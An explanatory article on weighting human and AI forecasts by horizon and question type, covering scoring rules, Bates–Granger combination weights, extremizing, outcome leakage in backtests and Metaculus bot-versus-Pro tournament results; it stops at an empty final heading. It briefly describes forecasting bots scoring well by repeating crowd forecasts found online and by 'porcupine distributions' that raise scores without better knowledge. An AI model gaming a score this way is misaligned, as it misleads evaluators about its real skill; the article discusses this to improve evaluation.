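# Combining Human and AI Forecasts: How Much to Trust Each by Time Horizon and Question Type

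## Forecasters, scores and horizons

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, precedent and argument, whereas purely statistical forecasting runs a model on numerical data. People make judgmental forecasts for governments, companies and charities, and in public tournaments that score them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make them too, often on the same questions. Anyone with one probability from people and another from a model can average the two, but has to decide how much weight to give each.

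A forecast has the same parts whether a person or an AI makes it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write it as P(Z = 1 | I_t), the probability that the outcome Z is "yes" given the information I_t available to the forecaster before time t. The question specifies what counts as a yes and the date τ on which it "resolves", when its answer becomes known. The horizon is the time between t and τ.

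### Who forecasts

The best-known human forecasters came out of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s to find good ways of estimating the chances of geopolitical events. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) describe the winning strategy, which was to pick out the top performers each year and put them together in elite teams. After the first year, these were the top 2%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, the people chosen this way did not slip back toward the average, although some decline would be expected because part of any good year is luck. "Superforecaster" is now a trademark of the company Good Judgment Inc.

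Pro forecasters are a different group, chosen by Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can post probabilities and build a scored record. Metaculus picks them for their records there and hires them out to clients. One example, from Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters*, is a season of respiratory disease forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Subject experts know a field well but often have no record of scored forecasts in it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that even experts often forecast poorly in their own area. Open crowds include anyone who chooses to forecast. The community prediction on Metaculus is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight (Metaculus, *FAQ*). On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, and the price serves as the probability.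 Prices can move fast. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

An AI forecaster is a language model that outputs probabilities, either alone or with search and other tools. In the system that Alur and colleagues built, for example, several copies of the model receive the same question. Each writes its own search queries, reads the results, searches again based on what it found, and ends with its reasoning and a probability. Search matters because a model's own knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test that puts the same questions to people and models, search of this kind cut the error by about 7%.

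The copies often disagree, for example because one misses a key article or another starts from the wrong historical frequency. A plain average removes much of this noise. When the builders instead asked a supervising model to read all the runs and choose a final number, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave outliers too much weight. They then limited this model to finding the points of disagreement and running further searches to settle them.

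The last step is recalibration. Language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event that should get 85% may get 60%. Platt scaling corrects this by moving the forecasts away from 50%. It converts the probability to log-odds, multiplies by a constant fitted on past questions, and adds a second fitted constant. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 8 to 1 (89%), and 20% becomes 11%.

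### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong, so scores are meaningful only over many questions. One test is calibration, which checks whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration alone is a poor way to rank forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins rather than one in ten, but it is plainly more useful.

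The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly, with the informed one averaging 0.0085 over the 100 cardinals and the other 0.0099. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The two scores for forecasts of 70% and 90% are as follows.

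| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it fails | Log score if it happens | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

The bolder forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, both forecasts average a Brier score of 0.17, while a forecast of 80% averages 0.16. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. A forecast of 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen gets just under 1 on the Brier score, where 1 is the worst possible, but −6.9 on the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. A few overconfident misses can therefore ruin a logarithmic average.

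Many questions have numerical answers. Metaculus asked for the average of weekly US jobless claims in July 2021, and the answer was 395 thousand. A forecaster spreads probability over the possible values, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats that spread as a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the figure will be at most 380 thousand, at most 381 thousand, and so on. It adds up the Brier scores over every threshold x. This is the integral of (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])², where F(x) is the probability given to "x or less", y is the true value, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true value, so a guess of 385 thousand would have scored 10 thousand. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity, so researchers have to rescale it before they average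 across questions.

### Horizon and question type

Horizon is how far ahead a forecast is. Question type covers the format of the answer (yes or no, a number, one option from a list) and whether the question concerns a regular data series or a one-off event. The two can vary independently. At short range, next month's jobless claims are part of a data series, while the release of Grok 4 was a one-off event. At very long range, Metaculus gives the US score in the 2050 *Freedom in the World* report, which is part of a data series, as an example of a well-posed question. It also has a live question on which of several AI futures will occur before 2050, which does not concern a data series.

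Some combinations of horizon and question type are much more common than others. Researchers who need many answers soon rely on data series, which can supply new questions automatically and settle them within weeks, while people who ask about distant decades mostly want to know about upheavals. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which 4,375 came from data series, 3,220 of them from a single database of armed conflict. Those questions follow a handful of templates. The questions taken from prediction markets cover a far wider range of topics, and some run to the end of 2050. Sorting such a collection by horizon alone would therefore partly sort it by type.

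The method behind an "AI" forecast can depend on the question type. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that starts from a historical frequency on data-series questions and from the market price on market questions. For series from the data library DBnomics, the system skips the language model and works from the most similar past cases, so a good score on those series is not evidence about a language model's judgement at short range.

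How quickly information becomes outdated also depends on the subject. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that, in the intelligence tournaments, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. It adds that this may not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather is useful for days while information about the climate is useful for decades.

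### Why raw scores mislead across horizons

On a fixed set of events, forecasts generally score worse the further ahead they are made. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on prediction-market events, found that both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. The pattern can reverse when the short-range and long-range forecasts are about different questions. In a 2021 Rethink Priorities analysis of 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, forecasts more than five years out had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those less than a year out (0.162). The most likely explanation is that the long-range questions were easier, because many were about whether something would happen, and it mostly didn't.

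If a share b of events happens, a forecaster who knows only that share averages a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.0475 when b is 5%, though the forecaster has no insight into any single question in either case. Changing the deadline has a similar effect. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each year, this forecaster averages 0.09 on whether it happens within one year. Over seven years the chance passes 50% and the average worsens to 0.25. Over thirty years the chance is 96% and the average improves to 0.04.

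Short-horizon questions can be easy for the same reason. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no", because such institutions move slowly.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids most of this. Alur and colleagues report that superforecasters' median forecasts in ForecastBench scored 0.074 on 76 market questions and 0.111 on the 498-question set that contained them, a difference that reflects the questions rather than a change in skill. The general public's median scored 0.145 on the same 498 questions, and that gap from the superforecasters does reflect the forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a constant forecast at the overall frequency, and compares pairs of models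 only on questions that both answered. Forecasts also have to be made at the same time, since whoever answers a day later has an extra day of news.

Researchers can isolate the effect of horizon by forecasting the same question on different dates. Alur and colleagues did this with 322 markets, asking about each at five points in its life. This doesn't fully isolate horizon, though, because a question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve "yes" early but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Forecasts that turn out to have had short horizons will therefore include more questions that resolved "yes", and the forecaster could not have known in advance which forecasts those were.

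### Backtests, leakage and copied forecasts

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. But a model will be obsolete years before its five-year forecasts can be graded, so researchers also run backtests, in which they ask about events already decided and try to keep information about the outcome from the model. They call it leakage when such information reaches the model.

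When a model is tested on past questions, the choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher put the question to a model in 2025 because its answer was already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that allowed such deductions.

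Search is the larger source of leakage. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, restricted Google searches for 393 settled Metaculus questions to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. Sites update pages without changing their dates and show current headlines beside old articles. A model then forecast 93 questions for which the answer had leaked. It scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. A gap that size could make a forecaster who does no better than chance look like an expert.

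The model's own training text can also leak outcomes, and even faint traces can distort its score. If a model with no leaked information would have given a 60% chance to an event that later happened, its Brier score would have been 0.16. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which removes three quarters of the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result and shows that the usual check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, fails. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoffs, where memory could not help. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern auditors read as leakage, because the models knew more about the months close to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove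 that backtest scores alone cannot separate the effect of this more recent knowledge from leakage. Separating them requires outside information, such as a comparable model known to be free of leakage.

This error is probably larger at longer horizons. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in about 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, because older pages have had more time to be updated. A backtest of four-year forecasts has to start at least four years ago, so the longest horizons tend to get the evidence with the most leakage. An AI's strong backtest results therefore deserve more suspicion at long horizons than at one month.

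Copying is a separate problem that can also affect live tests. Many test questions come from sites where people have already posted probabilities, and a model that can search may find them. Paleka and colleagues point to a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, where people had been betting and explaining their bets since May 2023. A model could match the crowd by repeating its forecast. Human forecasters can see the crowd's forecast too, but they have an incentive to beat it. Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure how much a model improves on the crowd. If a model's 62% is mostly the crowd's 60% picked up from a web page, averaging the two counts the crowd twice and adds almost nothing to a combined forecast.

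Suppose someone has independent human and AI probabilities for the same question, made on the same day. The simplest way to combine them is p = w × p_AI + (1 − w) × p_human, where w is the AI's weight. A single value of w would give the AI the same weight on next month's jobless claims as on the state of the world in 2050. Should w change with the horizon? If so, how much of that change is due to the kinds of questions people ask at each horizon?

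## The theory of weighting two forecasts

Bates and the economist Clive Granger argued against the common practice of keeping only the better of two forecasts in a 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), because "the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information". One forecaster may have evidence that the other lacks, or may assume a different relationship between the same variables. Their main example was a pair of statistical forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. According to the figures reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150. Those numbers imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two sets of errors, low enough for many of them to cancel.

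### The best weight

With w again as the model's weight, the combined error is w times the model's error plus 1 − w times the human error. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

w²·s_m² + (1 − w)²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m

Here s_h and s_m are the error spreads of the human and the model, meaning the square root of each one's average squared error, and r is the correlation between their errors. On yes-or-no questions the squared spread is the average Brier score, so a spread of 0.30 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.09. The expression is a U-shaped curve in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point, the Bates–Granger weight:

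w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

Clements (2017) sets out the full derivation in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. The derivation assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that each forecast's errors average zero.

The denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which is positive unless they always agree. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the numerator, s_h(s_h − r·s_m), and the model gets a positive weight only if r is below s_h/s_m. This is always true when the model is more accurate than the human, and it is also true of a less accurate model if its errors are different enough from the human's.

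Suppose the human has a spread of 0.30 and the model is slightly worse at 0.32. The threshold is 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94. The table shows the effect of changing only the correlation.

| Error correlation r | Model's best weight | Brier score of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 42% | 0.076 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.089 |
| 0.95 | −12% | 0.090 |

Each forecaster's accuracy is the same across the rows, but the model's weight falls from nearly half to below zero. The combination also improves less on the human's score of 0.090 as the correlation rises, removing about 15% of the error at a correlation of 0.6 and less than 1% at 0.9.

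High correlation also makes the weight very sensitive to small differences in skill. Two equally accurate forecasters get 50% each at any correlation below 1. If the model's spread rises from 0.30 to 0.32, its weight falls from 50% to 42% when r is 0.6, but from 50% to 18% when r is 0.9. Anyone combining two forecasters who mostly make the same mistakes therefore has to know their relative accuracy very precisely.

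### Letting the horizon change

All three quantities can depend on the horizon. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of the formula for any number of forecasters. This version uses the variances and correlations of errors at one specified horizon, so each horizon can have its own weights. Forecasts of a fixed event generally get worse at longer horizons, but that alone doesn't determine whether a forecaster's weight rises or falls. The next table starts from a short horizon and shows four ways both forecasts could get worse.

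| Situation | s_h | s_m | r | Model's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 42% |
| Long: both spreads grow by a quarter | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 42% |
| Long: the human worsens more | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 56% |
| Long: the model worsens more | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 28% |
| Long: both grow by a quarter and errors become more alike | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 18% |

The spreads affect the weight only through their ratio, so the weight doesn't change when both spreads grow by the same proportion. The second and last rows have identical accuracy but very different weights. A graph of each forecaster's accuracy by horizon is therefore not enough to determine how to weight them, however good the data.

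Theory doesn't determine whether human and model errors should become more or less correlated as the forecast horizon lengthens. At short range, people and models may rely on the same news and miss the same surprises. At long range, their errors may be more alike because both fall back on the same historical frequencies, or less alike because they use different theories of how the world changes.

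### Chance that neither forecaster can foresee

Some of what decides an outcome cannot be predicted from any evidence available when the forecasts are made, and this adds the same error to every forecast. This shared error is one reason forecasters' errors look more alike at long horizons, but Elliott (2011) proves in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* that it does not affect the best weights.

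Let q be the best probability anyone could give with all the available evidence. The gap between q and the outcome is chance, and C is its average square. Each forecaster also makes mistakes about q. Let H and M be the average squares of the human's and the model's mistakes, and K the average product of the two. If chance is unrelated to the mistakes, then s_h² = C + H, s_m² = C + M, and r·s_h·s_m = C + K. Substituting these into the formula gives

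w = (H − K) / (H + M − 2K)

with no C in it.

For example, let H be 0.01, M be 0.04 and K be zero. When C is 0.05, the Brier scores are 0.06 for the human and 0.09 for the model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.68. Raising C to 0.20 makes the scores 0.21 and 0.24 and the correlation 0.89. The model's best weight is 20% in both cases, even though the higher correlation makes the model look almost redundant. The added chance raises the correlation but also brings the ratio of the two spreads closer to 1, and the effects on the weight cancel exactly.

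Growing uncertainty alone therefore gives no reason to trust either source relatively more at long range. It also can't explain the last row of the table above, where the correlation rises but the ratio of spreads doesn't. That requires the forecasters' own mistakes to become more alike. Such shared mistakes seem to be common among human experts. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, studied pairs of professional forecasters of US economic growth and used a simple statistical model to estimate what was predictable each quarter. The forecasters' errors relative to that estimate were positively correlated in every pair, and strongly in most.

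Chance does change how much the exact weight matters and how easily anyone can measure it. In the example, a plain 50–50 average scores about 8% worse than the best combination when C is 0.05, but only 2% worse when C is 0.20. Elliott ran simulations with three forecasters, in which the best weights were 75% for one and 12.5% for each of the others, and estimated the weights from at least 40 past rounds. As the standard deviation of the shared chance rose from 1 to 7, the estimated weight for the best forecaster still averaged about 75%. But plain averaging went from 26% worse than the estimated weights to 2.5% better, because random error in each estimate eventually reduced accuracy more than the ideal weights could improve it.

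The cancellation requires H, M and K to stay the same, and on yes-or-no questions they may not. If 30% of events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Part of this variance is due to chance, and evidence can predict the rest. When chance accounts for more of it, q stays closer to 30%. If both forecasters also stay closer to 30%, their mistakes may shrink in proportion, which would leave the weight unchanged. If the model moves toward the historical frequency while people keep making bold forecasts, the model should get more weight because the two handle uncertainty differently.

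### Adjusting a forecast already in hand

Often someone already has a forecast g, such as a market price, and wants to know how far to move it toward a model's forecast f. The adjusted forecast is g + k(f − g). A k of 0 ignores the model, and a k of 1 replaces the existing forecast with it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, minimise the average Brier score of this adjusted forecast and get

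k = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where y is the outcome and E means the average over questions. When g is the human forecast, this is the Bates–Granger weight in another form, since f − g is the difference between the two errors. It is easier to interpret, though. The top of the fraction measures whether the existing forecast tends to be too high when the model is below it and too low when the model is above it. The improvement in the Brier score is E[(f − g)(g − y)]² / E[(f − g)²].

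Suppose a market gives 70% on every question in a set, and a model gives 55% on half of them and 85% on the other half. The events happen 67% of the time in the first half and 73% in the second. The model is a much worse forecaster than the market, since it misses the true frequency by 12 points and the market misses by only 3. But the model is still useful, because it differs from the market in the right direction. The formula gives k = 0.2, and moving the market's 70% a fifth of the way toward the model's forecasts gives the true frequencies of 67% and 73%.

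Tiwari and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's "replacement advantage", whether it beats the existing forecast on its own, from its "combination value", how much it can improve that forecast when the two are combined. In their tests, some models had combination value without a replacement advantage. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when combining language models with each other in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. In 11 of the 16 groups they studied, a weighted pair of weaker models outperformed the group's strongest model.

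A negative k means that the best adjustment moves the market's forecast away from the model's. This can happen when both forecasters react to the same misleading evidence and the model reacts more strongly. If an alarming news story pushes the market 5 points too high and the model 15 points too high, the 10-point gap is a sign that the market has overreacted too. The best k is then −0.5, which subtracts the market's 5-point error. A k of zero, by contrast, means that the model's disagreements with the market don't help predict the market's errors. A negative k is more fragile because it depends on the model continuing to exaggerate the same mistakes, and it can push a combined probability below 0 or above 1.

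Bias can distort the weight in either direction. Clements describes a later re-analysis of another of Bates and Granger's examples, an index of output for gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965. Forecasts from a straight-line trend had a total squared error of 263, and those from an exponential trend had 84. Giving the straight line a weight of 16% reduced the error to 79, mainly because its forecasts were too low and the exponential's were too high. Once each forecast was adjusted for its own average past error, the exponential trend alone had an error of 77, and the best weight on the straight line became −22%. Something similar could happen when people give overconfident probabilities and a model gives underconfident ones. The model would receive weight because it pulls the average toward 50%, but recalibrating the human forecasts could do the same without the model.

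The formula also gives the gain from using a separate k for each horizon instead of a single k. Tiwari and colleagues derive this gain for any division of questions into groups. It is a sum over the groups, where each group adds its share of the questions times the average squared disagreement between the two sources in that group times the squared difference between the group's best k and the best overall k. Suppose half the questions are short-range with a best k of 0.2, half are long-range with a best k of 0.4, and the sources typically differ by 15 points. Separate weights then improve the Brier score by 0.15² × 0.1², or about 0.0002, which is negligible next to a typical score of 0.1. With best values of 0.1 and 0.7, the improvement is 0.002. Separate weights are worth using only if the best values are far apart or the two sources disagree a lot.

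### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The combined forecast so far has been an average of probabilities. The main alternative is to convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those, and convert back. With equal weights, the combined odds are the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. The two methods give similar results for moderate forecasts but diverge near 0 and 1.

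| Two forecasts | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% and 99% | 74.5% | 91% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

In log odds, going from 90% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 90%, so averaging log odds gives a confident forecaster more influence than averaging probabilities does. This helps if the confidence is justified, but if it isn't, a single forecast of 99.9% can move the combined forecast almost all the way to 99.9%, and a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% overrides everything else. The Bates–Granger weight minimises squared error for averages of probabilities, and it may not be the best weight for log odds.

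*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) describes how random error distorts averages of probabilities. A person whose considered view is 95% can err by 20 points on the low side but by no more than 5 on the high side. Random error near the ends of the scale therefore pulls the average toward 50%. Averaging log odds, which have no upper or lower limit, arguably avoids this problem, as does taking the median.

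### Extremizing, and when shared evidence makes it wrong

Their other reason applies even to forecasters who make no random errors. In 2010 Ranjan and Gneiting proved that the average of different probabilities is underconfident even when each is well calibrated. Researchers often correct for this by extremizing, or pushing the average away from 50%. A common method multiplies the log odds of the average by a constant greater than 1, as in Platt scaling. For example, a constant of 2 squares the odds.

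An example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows where the underconfidence comes from. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw separate flips, each head doubles the odds, so the right answer is 4/5. Any weighted average of the two forecasts is 2/3, which is too low when the flips were separate. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so deciding whether to extremize requires knowing what the forecasters saw.

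Numerical forecasts have the same problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, whether they are probabilities or quantities. If two analysts start from a shared expectation of 100 and each has separate evidence that raises it by 10, both forecast 110, and so does any weighted average of the two, but the evidence together supports 120. The Bates–Granger weight is therefore the best only among averages whose weights add up to 1.

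*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains the error as double counting. Each forecaster's probability already includes the base rate, the frequency with which such events happen, and averaging leaves too much of it in the result. The correction should therefore push the average away from the base rate, which may be far from 50%. The paper uses the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, which falls on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%, each has evidence that raises the odds of rain almost fourfold, and applying both increases to the base rate gives about 62%. The usual correction of squaring the odds would wrongly lower the forecast from 30% to 16%. This mistake would be easy to make because many forecasting questions are about rare events.

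Shared information can reverse the correction. In another of Lichtendahl and colleagues' examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, starting with no idea of the default rate. Each sees the results of two past loans. One sees two defaults and estimates 75%, and the other sees one default and one repayment and estimates 50%, for an average of 62.5%. If the four loans are all different, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67%. If the experts saw one loan in common, it must have been a default. That leaves two defaults in three loans and a right answer of 60%, so the average is too extreme. A person and a language model that have read the same articles are closer to the case with a shared loan, and even more so if the model has found the crowd's forecast online.

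How much to extremize may therefore depend on the horizon in two ways. In the model that Satopää and colleagues develop, many small pieces of evidence together decide an outcome that starts at 50%, and each forecaster sees some fraction of them. The right amount of extremizing generally grows with the total evidence the forecasters have and with how little of it they share. Applied to two equally informed forecasters who both say 70%, the model gives these combined probabilities:

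| Evidence each has seen | None in common | Half in common | All in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| 40% | 97% | 79% | 70% |

If forecasters have seen 10% of the evidence years before an event and 40% a month before, and the overlap in their evidence stays the same, their combined forecast should be extremized more at the shorter horizon. But the overlap affects the correction more than the amount of evidence does, and it may grow as the event approaches and everyone follows the same news. That would call for less extremizing at short range.

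People usually fit the strength of the correction to past results. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reduces it to a single number and applies it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts. The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this extra degree of freedom leaves room to tune the correction to the questions at hand. A value fitted to questions that resolve within months reflects how much evidence was available at that range and how much of it forecasters shared, so there is no reason to expect the same value at ten years. A value fitted to a crowd of people also doesn't carry over to a person paired with an AI forecaster, whose builders may already have moved its probabilities away from 50% by recalibration.

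## Live tournaments between professional forecasters and bots

Choosing how much weight to give human and AI forecasts requires forecasts from both on the same events, made at about the same time, without leaked outcomes or copying. Metaculus has collected such forecasts since the third quarter of 2024 in a tournament series now called FutureEval. A team of Pro forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

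### How the spring 2026 round worked

The round ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026, with 173 bots, 111 of them from outside Metaculus. A new question opened every two hours, and the bots had an hour and a half to answer it. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. All 297 questions that counted resolved between January and May, so no forecast was made more than about five months ahead.

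Metaculus randomly selected 100 of the questions for ten Pros to forecast and was able to score 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they had less time but could have fresher news than a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast.

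The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros never saw. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favored bots that were lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, it was the median for each option, rescaled so that the medians added up to 100%. On numeric questions, it was the average of the members' probability distributions.

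The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros), where each p is the probability a team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave that outcome 60% and the bots 50%, the bots score −18. Zero means equal accuracy, and a positive average means the bots did better.

### Six rounds of scores

| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
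| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

At a score of −20, the bots would typically give 49% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%, and at −1.25 they would give it 59%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is the source of the summer result and reports a p-value of 0.935, from which the interval in the table is calculated. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the Pros' 0.26-point lead would still appear in almost every sample. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

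The first four rounds had no clear trend. Metaculus points out that the true gap could have been about −15 in all of them, since that value lies inside all four intervals. Most of the gap then disappeared between mid-2025 and early 2026, but the exact timing is unknown because there was no Pro comparison in between. A weight fitted to the 2025 results would have given the bots far too little influence a year later.

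The spring interval runs from a bot lead of more than 2 points to a Pro lead of nearly 5, so the 2026 results don't prove that the teams are equal. The interval's width implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. At that spread, a lead of 1.25 points would need about 800 shared questions to reach the usual threshold of significance. That would take eight rounds of this size, and the bots would change long before the last one.

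The Pros scored better on 64% of the spring questions. A split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win any given question. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, possibly because the Pros gave more extreme probabilities. Suppose the Pros give 95% to events that the bots give 90%. The Pros score 5 points more than the bots each time the event happens and 69 fewer when it doesn't, so the teams tie if such events happen about 93% of the time. In that case the best forecast lies between the two, and combining them helps.

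The teams' forecasts have also become more alike. The standard deviation of the scores was about 42 points in Q2 2025, more than twice as high as in spring 2026. If one team gives an outcome 50%, a score difference of 18 points means the other gives it about 60%.

If the two teams are equally accurate and so get equal weights, averaging their forecasts on yes-or-no questions improves the Brier score by a quarter of their average squared disagreement. That is 0.01 if the teams typically differ by 20 percentage points, but only 0.0025 if they differ by 10. As the bots' accuracy and forecasts get closer to the Pros', the bots should get more weight, but the exact weight matters less.

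### How much the question-type split can bear

Metaculus also reports the scores by answer format. The numeric figure for spring covers the 21 questions with continuous answers. Another six numeric questions had a limited set of possible answers, such as whole numbers of aircraft deliveries.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
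| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The samples are very small, so the spring column is only weak evidence for giving AI more weight on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions. If scores within each format vary as much as scores overall, the 95% intervals are roughly −7 to 2 for yes-or-no questions, −19 to 9 for multiple choice and −5 to 12 for numeric questions, all of which include zero. A difference as large as the 6 points between numeric and yes-or-no questions would arise by chance about one time in five.

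Even this probably gives the numeric result too much weight. Metaculus gave no interval for it because the sample was small and the scores failed a normality test. It advises readers not to put much trust in any of the three figures.

The earlier column is another reason for caution, because in Q2 2025 the bots did worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions, the reverse of spring 2026. Someone who set weights by format in 2025 would have trusted the bots less on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions, just before numeric questions became their best format. Multiple choice, however, was the bots' weakest format in Q1 2025, Q2 2025 and spring 2026. That is some reason to lean slightly toward people on multiple-choice questions, although the spring 2026 figure comes from only nine questions.

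Some of the difference on numeric questions may come from the tools for entering forecasts. Bots submit a full probability curve through a programming interface, while people shape theirs by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers when only a whole number was possible. The resulting curve, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", raises the score without better knowledge of the outcome. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

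Answer format is also only a rough guide to what forecasting a question requires. The average US price of gasoline in April and the number of vehicles Tesla delivers are both numeric, but forecasters can project the gasoline price from weekly prices, while deliveries depend on a single company. The spring questions covered 17 subject categories, from elections to space, with an average of fewer than six shared questions per category. That is too few to tell whether bots are relatively better at economics or at politics.

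### One forecaster or ten

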